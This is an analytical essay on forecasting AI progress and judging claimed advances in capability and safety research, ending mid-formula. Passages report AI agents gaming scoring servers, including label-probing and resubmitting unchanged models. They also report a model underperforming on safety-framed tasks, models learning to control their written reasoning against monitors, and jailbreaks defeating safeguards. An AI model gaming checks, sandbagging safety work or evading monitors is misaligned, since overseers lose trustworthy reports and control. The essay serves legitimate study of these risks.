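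Much of the progress credited to algorithms may come from better data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining training recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. The newer datasets helped more than the newer recipes. A team that changes its data and its algorithm together can therefore easily credit the wrong one for an improvement.

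Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, better learning algorithms have probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He doubts the estimate of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and suspects that it counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. Counting the restoration as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counting all the new chips as extra computing power would credit the same improvement twice.

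As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better data 8, learning algorithms 5 and faster software 2.5, which multiply to 600. Other splits would fit the total equally well, and Byrnes stresses that he has never trained a large language model. Still, the example shows how a large fall in cost can include only a modest algorithmic gain.

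The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides cleaner data. Participants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on the same eight chips, and they document every record. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) combined these records with GPT-2's history and estimated gains of about 1.6 times a year from 2019 to 2026 with data held constant. Including better data and better use of it raised the estimate to about 2.2 times a year. Most records improved only modestly on the previous one.

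These results may not carry over fully to large models. The competition's founder has said some of the tricks are unlikely to scale, and Gundlach suspects some competitors have tailored their methods too closely to the benchmark. The benchmark also misses changes that help mainly at large scale. The figure could therefore be too high or too low for the biggest models.

| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year |
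|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling | At most about 1.3 times |
| Gundlach | Small models from 2019 to 2026, with data held constant | 1.6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining from 2012 to 2023, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining from 2012 to 2023 | About 3 times |
| Epoch AI | All training, including better data | 10 times (80% range: 2 to 50) |
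| MIRI | Catching up with existing models from 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |

The estimates disagree mostly because they cover different things. A forecaster predicting when a smaller developer will match today's best model should start from the catch-up figures, with their wide ranges. For the effect of another year of improvements to pretraining algorithms, 1.3 to 1.6 is a better starting point, though a change as important as the Transformer would make it far too low. None of the lower figures includes the full benefit of training after pretraining, such as teaching models to reason at length. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained the equivalent of about ten times more computing power on some benchmarks.

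An annual rate of improvement cannot show whether a particular method works. Even if the whole field improves tenfold in a year, a twofold gain reported in a new paper may still come from comparing the method with a badly tuned baseline.

### From a halved training cost to a probability

Suppose a laboratory claims that its new optimizer halves the computing power needed for training. The laboratory tried 20 variants of the optimizer on a model with a billion parameters and reported the best, but ran AdamW only once, with the usual settings. Another company is planning a model with 100 billion parameters and wants to know the chance that the new optimizer would cut the computing power it needs by at least 10%.

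Noise explains little of a twofold gain. In the 2021 audit, the baseline's loss averaged 2.18 over repeated short runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.005, or 0.23%. Multiplying by 20, as in the optimizer calculation, converts this to about 5% of computing power. If 20 variants were equally good, the one that scored best would look better than it is by about 1.9 standard deviations on average, or 9% of computing power. Correcting for that reduces the gain from 2 to about 1.8.

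The weak baseline is a bigger problem. When Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW properly, the better alternatives were about 1.3 times as fast in models of up to 520 million parameters. Until the new optimizer has been compared fairly, 1.3 is a reasonable guess for its speedup if it works.

A gain may shrink as models get larger. In the optimizer benchmark, the gain fell from 1.4 to 1.1, which leaves 28% of it on a logarithmic scale, but in the reply it did not fall. For a gain of 1.3, these results give a range from 1.08 (1.3^0.28) to the full 1.3. The company's model would be far larger than any in either study, so this range may be too narrow.

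The last adjustment is for overlap with methods the company already uses. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the combined gain was a factor of 7.9 instead of 21.7, which is about 67% as large on a logarithmic scale. Raising the two ends of the range to the power 0.67 gives 1.05 and 1.19. This correction is rough because overlap depends on the particular methods.

| After adjusting for | Estimated gain | Saving in computing power |
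|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the announcement) | 2.0 | 50% |
| Noise and the choice of the best variant | 1.8 | 46% |
| A well-tuned baseline | 1.3 | 23% |
| Scale | 1.08 to 1.3 | 7% to 23% |
| Overlap | 1.05 to 1.19 | 5% to 16% |

These figures assume that the optimizer works. To save at least 10%, it must pass three tests, and the probabilities for them are partly a matter of judgement:

- It has a gain of about 1.3 or more against a well-tuned AdamW. Four of the ten alternatives in the benchmark managed this in smaller models, and the new optimizer's large reported gain is a reason to be somewhat more hopeful, so the chance is perhaps 40% to 70%.
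- It keeps most of that gain in a model 100 times as large. The two optimizer studies disagree about this, so 40% to 70% is again reasonable.
- It trains without breaking down. In the Tencent audit, 9 of 12 modifications did so at 3 billion parameters, and the company could fix some problems by adjusting the settings, which suggests 75% to 90%.

Multiplying the low values gives 12%, the middle values about 25%, and the high values 44%. The chance that the company halves the computing power it needs is much lower, probably below 5%. Four of the optimizers in the benchmark had earlier been claimed to double training speed, and none of them sped it up by more than 1.4 times.

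Better evidence could change the estimate quickly. If an independent team tuned both optimizers and found a gain of 1.4 at each of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the company might raise the three probabilities to 95%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to about 72%. Another result at 1 billion parameters would help much less, because it would not show whether the gain lasts in larger models.

A 25% chance that a new optimizer works can be enough to justify testing it. If the full training run would cost $100 million and a successful optimizer would save 16%, the expected saving is about $4 million. Spending $1 million on fair comparisons at several model sizes would probably be worthwhile, provided the company also checks the finished models on the tasks it cares about.

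## Judging a claimed advance in AI safety

A company that doubts a new optimizer can train a model with it and compare the cost. It is much harder to check whether a method has made a model safe. The method has to work when people try to defeat it, in situations too rare to turn up in a test, and in future models that may be far more capable than the ones its inventors used.

### What a safety result has to survive

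Researchers can show that a model is able to prove a theorem by having it prove one. Safety researchers usually want to show that a model will not do something, such as lie to its user, which no single demonstration can establish. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) adds that capability researchers mostly report average performance, while safety depends on the worst cases.

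Some of those worst cases are deliberate. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety rules, and an attacker who fails can try again. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, 95% of the people who try 300 times will get past it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

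Other failures are rare. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate p that remains plausible at the 95% level solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives roughly p = 3/n. A thousand clean tests therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. A model that misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations would pass all thousand tests 99% of the time. If people then had 10 million conversations a day with it, it would misbehave about 100 times a day.

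This arithmetic assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and might behave better as a result. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models, even though they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

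Tests also go out of date, because a scenario that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Engineers in other fields would find such problems by putting the product into use and fixing what breaks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers of very powerful AI can't rely on this, because the first serious failure might be catastrophic.

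### Nine AI agents and a weak teacher

One way to study future models is to build a small version of the problem. People may one day have to train AI systems that are more capable than they are. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model plays the part of the people and labels the examples used to train a stronger model. Researchers then measure how close the strong model comes to what it could have learned from correct labels. This is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

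PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The student is a strong model trained on labels from a weak model, the teacher. The ceiling is the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling 80%, a student that is right 64.6% of the time closes 23% of the gap between them, which is a PGR of 0.23. A student that is right 79.4% of the time has a PGR of 0.97.

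*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported these two main results in April 2026 from an experiment in Anthropic's research programme. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

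Each agent had a different, deliberately vague starting direction. The agents devised methods, ran experiments, shared their findings on a forum, and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Without separate starting directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score.

The comparison favoured the agents. They worked for 800 hours, whereas two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked and see how each one scored on the test data. Some retrained a model from many random starting points and kept whichever version scored best. Others worked out the correct label for an example by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team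 detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up. But even an honest agent that sees hundreds of test scores tends to end up with a method that suits that particular test.

Testing the ideas on other data is a fairer check. Wen and colleagues took two ideas from the chat task and applied them to judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems, changing only the settings. The best idea reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still double the best human-tuned result. The second reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at judging code. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgments from before any training, which were much less accurate for code.

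The last test used Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and the company's own training system. The team tested one of the other leading ideas, not the one that had scored 0.97. This idea estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, and it had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Wen and colleagues blame the strong model's initial preferences, which the method uses to correct the teacher's labels. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers had asked the model only for a one-word choice between two answers, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better. They also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data used to develop them.

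The explanation is plausible, since the second idea had failed on code for a similar reason. But it was offered after the failure, and nobody has shown that the proposed fix works. One trial of one idea also can't establish that such methods fail in commercial models. A forecaster should treat the 0.97 as good evidence of what agents can do with a clearly scored problem, but as weak evidence that a company could use the result.

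### Ten alignment failures

An experiment published in August 2026 had better results in larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each kind, five agents proposed ways to retrain a small model, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

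Several rules made it harder to game the score. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and a method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the remaining gap it closed on each. A method that closed 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks would therefore score zero, although the ordinary average is 50%. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. They also kept one benchmark for each failure completely hidden from the agents.

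For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark. The gains held in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In almost every comparison, the treated models also behaved better in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI system talks to another and tries to draw out bad behaviour. But when agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

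| | April experiment | August experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents optimised | One score on one dataset | Three to five benchmarks at once |
| Test data | The agents saw their scores on it | One benchmark stayed hidden |
| Other tests | Worked in mathematics, mixed results in coding | Improved nearly all conversational audits |
| Larger models | No clear gain in a commercial model | Gains held in models up to 4.7 times as large |

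The two results for larger models are compatible, because commercial systems are far larger than a model 4.7 times the size of a small one. The tasks also differed, and stopping a known bad behaviour may be easier than getting a strong model to learn from unreliable labels.

As a human baseline, 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

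Chen and colleagues warn that the winner's curse inflates the agents' score, because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all methods were equally good, luck would add about 2.65 standard deviations to the best of 150, as in the earlier example of worthless methods. It would add only 1.0 to the best of four, which is about how many human ideas there were per failure. The agents would then appear to win by at least 1.6 standard deviations without having a better method. The researchers therefore treat the contest as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. Selection explains much less of the results on the hidden benchmark, because the agents never saw it.

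Some agents tried to exploit the same noise. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those 39 an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance.

In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 agents created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training (training to make a model behave as its developers intend). After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version needed only about 2,400 examples. It scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

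That is stronger evidence of practical use than the trial on Sonnet 4, but the 65% comes from the kind of audit that the agent was optimising for. A model can improve on ten known failures and still have others that nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extended training on other tasks, which commercial models often receive.

Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to be least reliable where nobody can score the answer, such as when judging whether test results show that a model is safe. Training rewards agents for work people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people miss. Many copies of one model may also make the same mistake, and their agreement would then look like independent confirmation.

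Agents may also do worse work on safety without anyone noticing. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI test of its GPT-6 Astra model. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions presented a coding task as safety research, and about 16% when they presented a matched task as capabilities research. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the model did this strategically. Whatever the reason, a safety method that fails when an agent tries it may deserve a second attempt by someone else.

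### Sparse autoencoders, from promise to a narrower use

Tests of behaviour would matter less if researchers could look inside a model and see what it was doing. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations, and a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to rebuild each list x from a few entries in a large dictionary:

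x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each f is that feature's strength. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the use of many features, so most of the strengths are zero for any given text. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one concept people could understand, such as deception.

Early results were encouraging. Anthropic's researchers found readable features first in a tiny model and then, by May 2024, in a much larger one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made scaling the method to larger models one of its two main goals. A review, *EIS XIII* (2024), objected that Anthropic had presented well-chosen examples and had not yet shown that the method could compete with other methods at finding and fixing problems in models.

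In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran that kind of comparison on the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks that the detector had not seen in training. The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the request if the total is high enough. Probes take little compute, and the idea behind them is decades older than sparse autoencoders.

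The probes were almost perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A detector using a single feature could not even fit its training examples. One with about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team moved most of its effort away from autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

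Other researchers had similar experiences. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2025, reported that detectors built on the features did not consistently add anything to simpler methods. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recalled that they had wanted the autoencoders to do better and had repeatedly found promising results, which vanished once they looked hard for a strong baseline. Much of the claimed advantage of new optimizers also disappeared when they were compared with stronger baselines.

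Later work raised doubts about whether the features are real parts of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. A design can therefore reproduce data fairly closely without finding most of the features that produced it.

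Korznikov and colleagues then compared autoencoders trained on real models with versions in which they had fixed some parts at random values. For readability, the random versions scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. The usual scores therefore can't show that an autoencoder has learned anything meaningful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that repeated training runs shared only about 30% of their features.

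The method still had uses. Smith and colleagues had used it to discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which a detector could have learned instead of harm. They thought simpler tools might also have found this, given more time. By June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool for investigating worrying behaviour, but also described practical problems. A short conversation can activate thousands of features, many of them about grammar. Training on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation produced features that an AI judge preferred as a full description of the turn 77% of the time, but these features were worse at telling one turn from another.

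Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an overview of the field, describes researchers giving up on a single master technique and adopting a larger set of tools. Sparse autoencoders are now one of those tools. People are still using them in 2026, but they have not so far made models readable, so a 2024 forecast that they would succeed could be judged right or wrong depending on the definition of success. Forecasters need to specify whether they expect a safety method to achieve its aim or only to remain in use.

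### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read it and look for plans to cheat or cause harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading AI companies and UK AISI, recommended the method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might stop working as developers change how they build models.

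Monitoring a model's written reasoning could fail in at least two ways. The model might become able to solve hard problems without writing anything down, or it might learn to control what it writes. In March 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. Later that year, it tested whether models could follow instructions to change their written reasoning. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-5.5 Thinking did so in 1.7% of cases when its reasoning was of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

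More general evidence points the same way. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues concluded in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, although they relied on two indirect measures. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in UK AISI's tests, some faster than the institute had expected in May.

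Unlike a drug, which will still work on the same disease a year later, a safety method may stop working because each new model can respond to it differently. The original finding about readable reasoning was true, and monitors that relied on it may have prevented real harm. But a forecaster should attach a date or model generation to such a claim, and lower the estimated probability that it still holds with each later generation.

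The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor because of shortened reasoning, training against a monitor or training on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved in all three. These were experimental models, so the result doesn't show that the training would work on a capable model that had become hard to monitor during ordinary development.

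### How much verification to demand

Navaie thinks safety research needs much stricter standards. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim. The sample was small and Navaie was the only rater, but finding none in ten would be unlikely if more than about 28% of alignment papers cited such a check. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, under which researchers would document their evidence and let outsiders check it.

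Running the code reveals problems that readers miss. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that reran 30 pieces of research on the inner workings of models, 20 of them produced by AI agents. It found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had identified, and 51 that they had missed. A system that could read the reports but not run the code agreed with the experts much less often. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but many of these failures were software faults such as missing packages, so the figure does not mean that 90% of the conclusions were wrong.

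Others accept weaker evidence because they need some protection now. According to the UK government, UK AISI's testers took minutes to find a jailbreak that works on nearly any request in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. A determined attacker will still get through, but many casual ones will give up. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent or limit the harm.

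Layers of safeguards help less if they share a weakness. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 2% of attacks defeat all three for a common reason, such as a disguise that no AI monitor detects, about 20 times as many get through. Estimating that overlap requires the kind of outside testing that Navaie wants.

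The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the right standard depends on how people will use the result. A company that adds a cheap, harmless safeguard to its existing ones loses little if the new one fails. If it uses the same safeguard to justify removing a monitor or releasing a more dangerous model, a mistake could do serious harm. Navaie similarly argues that the evidence should be stronger when a failure would be more severe and harder to reverse. The strictest verification is therefore most worthwhile for claims that lead someone to relax another protection.

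### From a safety claim to a forecast

Suppose a laboratory announces a training method that cuts deception by 80%. A model with four billion parameters lied in 30% of 500 test conversations before the training and 6% after it. The laboratory had tried 50 methods on this one benchmark and reported the best. Another company wants to know the chance that the method would at least halve deception in its next flagship model, including when testers push the model to lie.

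Luck accounts for some of the improvement. If all 50 methods were equally good, the best would look about 2.25 standard errors better than it is. With 500 conversations, a true rate of about 9% would typically produce a best result of 6%. The true cut would then be 70% instead of 80%, still well above half.

The bigger doubts are whether the result will hold on other tests and other models. The ranges below are judgements, and each assumes the method has passed the tests listed above it.

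| The method must at least halve deception | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| On benchmarks the laboratory did not use | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| In the flagship model | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| When testers push the model to lie | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| All of these | 4% | 10% | 21% |

The figure in the first row would be higher if the laboratory had optimised several benchmarks together, as the August experiment did. In that experiment, methods tuned to one benchmark did not generalise. Beating the untreated model is easier than halving its failures. For the second row, the August gains held in models up to 4.7 times as large, but the April idea gave no clear gain in a commercial model. The figure in the third row reflects the success of AISI's testers against every system, but it is softened because the method only has to reduce lying, not prevent it.

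The middle estimate is 10%. If the company also wants the method to work in the model after that, it might multiply by another 65%, which gives about 6%. The readability of reasoning fell within a single year, which is a reason not to go much higher.

The company could learn a lot from a modest experiment. Its own staff could apply the method to a mid-sized model, then measure deception on three new benchmarks and under pressure from testers. If deception fell by more than half in every case, the three middle values might rise to 90%, 65% and 65%, which multiply to 38%. Repeating the original benchmark with more conversations would barely change the estimate, because noise was not the main problem.

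No result of this kind would show that serious lies are rare enough. If the company can tolerate one serious lie in 100,000 conversations, then by the 3/n rule it needs about 300,000 realistic test conversations without a single one. Even those tests would miss lies that the model tells only when it believes nobody is testing it.

A 10% chance of working can still justify using the method, provided the company keeps its other safeguards. Suppose the flagship would otherwise tell 1,000 serious lies a month and a monitor catches 60% of them, leaving 400. If the method has a 10% chance of halving the number of lies and otherwise does nothing, adding it reduces the expected number of uncaught lies to 380. Replacing the monitor with the method raises the expected number to 950. Even if the method were certain to halve the lies, replacing the monitor would leave 500 uncaught, 100 more than with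 the monitor alone.

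## Forecasting the pace of progress when AI does the research

AI agents like those in Anthropic's April experiment can devise and test research ideas quickly and inexpensively, within days. If this becomes common everywhere, breakthrough claims could multiply much faster than useful results, because someone still has to check each claim and large successes may stay rare. The best public measurement of how AI labour changes a company's overall pace of research also comes from Anthropic.

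### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They studied internal benchmark scores, computing use and staff numbers, and held about 15 interviews. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

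The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. After October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models, including some unreleased ones, rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

If that is right, progress from better methods must have more than doubled. Suppose computing power and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total has risen from two units to four and computing power still contributes one, better methods now contribute three.

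Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analytical choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index could have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

A reader can apply the shrinkage formula to the logarithm of 1.9, since the figure is a ratio. That logarithm is 0.64, and the confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.16. Suppose the choice of analysis adds a typical error of 0.25, and true changes in a company's pace have a standard deviation of 0.3 around zero. Both figures are guesses. The multiplier is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.026 + 0.063), or about 0.5, and halving the logarithm lowers the estimate to about 1.4. METR has also seen evidence that outsiders can't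 see, so a reader who trusts its judgement has reason to shrink the estimate less.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had mattered a lot in late 2025. Employees' estimates were far higher than the measured gain. In informal polls, those using the strongest internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The measured gain and the employees' estimates could both be right if research needs more than labour. For example, if the pace of progress is proportional to labour to the power of one third, a twelvefold rise in labour makes progress 12^(1/3), or about 2.3, times as fast. Employees may also have exaggerated their productivity gains.

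Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that this implies researchers are more than twice as productive, not eight times. If they spend half their time on code, and their output is the square root of the product of code and other work, then eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The argument assumes that the extra code is useful. One reader of Kwa's post suggested that teams were instead testing more product ideas and finding good ones about as often as before.

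Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said explaining the speedup would risk giving others a road map.

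The redactions are a poor reason to expect an even faster pace than METR's estimate, although Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the public one. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about the conclusions.

METR said the estimate could be too high because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster, and because the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. METR said it could also be too low, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

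### The trend across all developers

Epoch AI's own index covers public models from many companies. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had already scored Astra by mid-September, and the trend would have added only about two points since then. However, Astra's own score rose from 166 in Epoch's *AI software progress* in September to 169 in November, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence of acceleration.

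The index had also sped up earlier. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures since 2023. The data fit best with separate trend lines for models that reason at length and models that don't, and the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. One new method can therefore make a trend steeper for years without AI doing any of the research. This is less of a problem for METR's comparison because reasoning models already existed for part of its baseline period, but a more recent change in method could have had a similar effect.

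### Fields where a computer can catch the error

AI should speed up research most where people can quickly tell good results from bad ones. In mathematics, researchers can write a proof in a language such as Lean and have a computer check every step, so nobody has to repeat the work with new data. A mistake can still get through if the formal statement differs from the problem people meant to solve, or if the checking software has a bug. Both risks are small compared with the roughly even chance that a psychology paper will fail to replicate.

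In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post on LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record was four in a full year, so the pace was about 16 times that rate. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

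The count measures fame, because djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them. At the same pace, mathematicians and AI would resolve the other 68 problems in about 13 months. The rate would then drop to zero even if mathematics as a whole were still speeding up, so the count would no longer measure progress.

A correct proof can be of little practical use, at least at first. The Fourier transform splits a signal into frequencies, and engineers use it in audio, medical scanners and wireless networks. The usual method takes about n log n operations for n numbers. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November it proved that the minimum in the standard model of such calculations is about n√(log n) operations, and the proof has passed a check in Lean, according to Andreas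 Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026).

For a million numbers, log n is about 20 (using base 2) and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method could in principle be 4.5 times as fast. But these formulas leave out constant factors. If the new method's constant were ten times as large, it would be faster only when √(log n) is above 10, which means n is above 2¹⁰⁰, more numbers than any computer could store. Programmers have also spent decades tuning existing software for real chips. A forecaster can therefore be almost certain that the theorem is true and still think it unlikely to speed up a scanner within a few years. The lower limit is useful sooner, because it rules out doing much better within that model.

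Software is harder to check than a proof because tests cover only part of what users need. METR's *Notes* describes a March 2026 study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. Checking takes even longer in medicine, where doctors may use a treatment for years before a trial overturns it.

### AI agents that replicate papers

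AI could also make empirical research easier to check. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) presents 310 tasks built from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its scientific uses. In each task, an agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and has 60 minutes to recreate the figure by running the experiment. The agent can use one seventh of an advanced chip, so it often must design a smaller version of the original experiment.

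The team trained an agent called Faraday on 242 of the tasks. Faraday is a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, that directs a larger OpenAI coding agent. It did better than both Claude Opus 4.8 and the coding agent alone on 73% of tasks in machine learning, the field it had trained on, and on 60% of tasks in other sciences. Its average advantage in the other sciences was modest, at 6% over Claude and 8% over the coding agent.

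An AI judge, which could inspect and rerun the code, scored the match with the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the method, use of the computing budget, and honesty. Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings from 20 human experts to check the judge. The experts also preferred Faraday in cases where the judge had, but that is weak evidence about cases where the judge may have missed a better rival.

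Two of the five marks are for agreement with the published paper. This works for training, because the missing figure is a known answer, but an agent that correctly found a famous result to be wrong could lose marks. Faraday's scores therefore don't show how many papers are true. Small experiments also can't show whether a training method works in a large model, where many methods fail.

Even so, a first check is now much cheaper. If each task uses a seventh of a chip for an hour, all 310 would take one chip about 44 hours, not counting the computing needed to run the AI models. Agents could look for missing details and faulty code in every new machine learning paper, and people could then use large computers to test the claims that pass.

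### What ten times more ideas would do

A small model shows how testing limits the value of ideas that are easy to generate. Suppose a team tries 1,000 ideas a year, 5% of them work, and a test identifies those 50 without error. Their gains follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5 and a minimum of one unit, so the average gain is 1.5/0.5, or 3 units, and the average total is 150 units a year.

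The largest of n gains has an even chance of being below x when

(1 − x^(−1.5))ⁿ = 0.5

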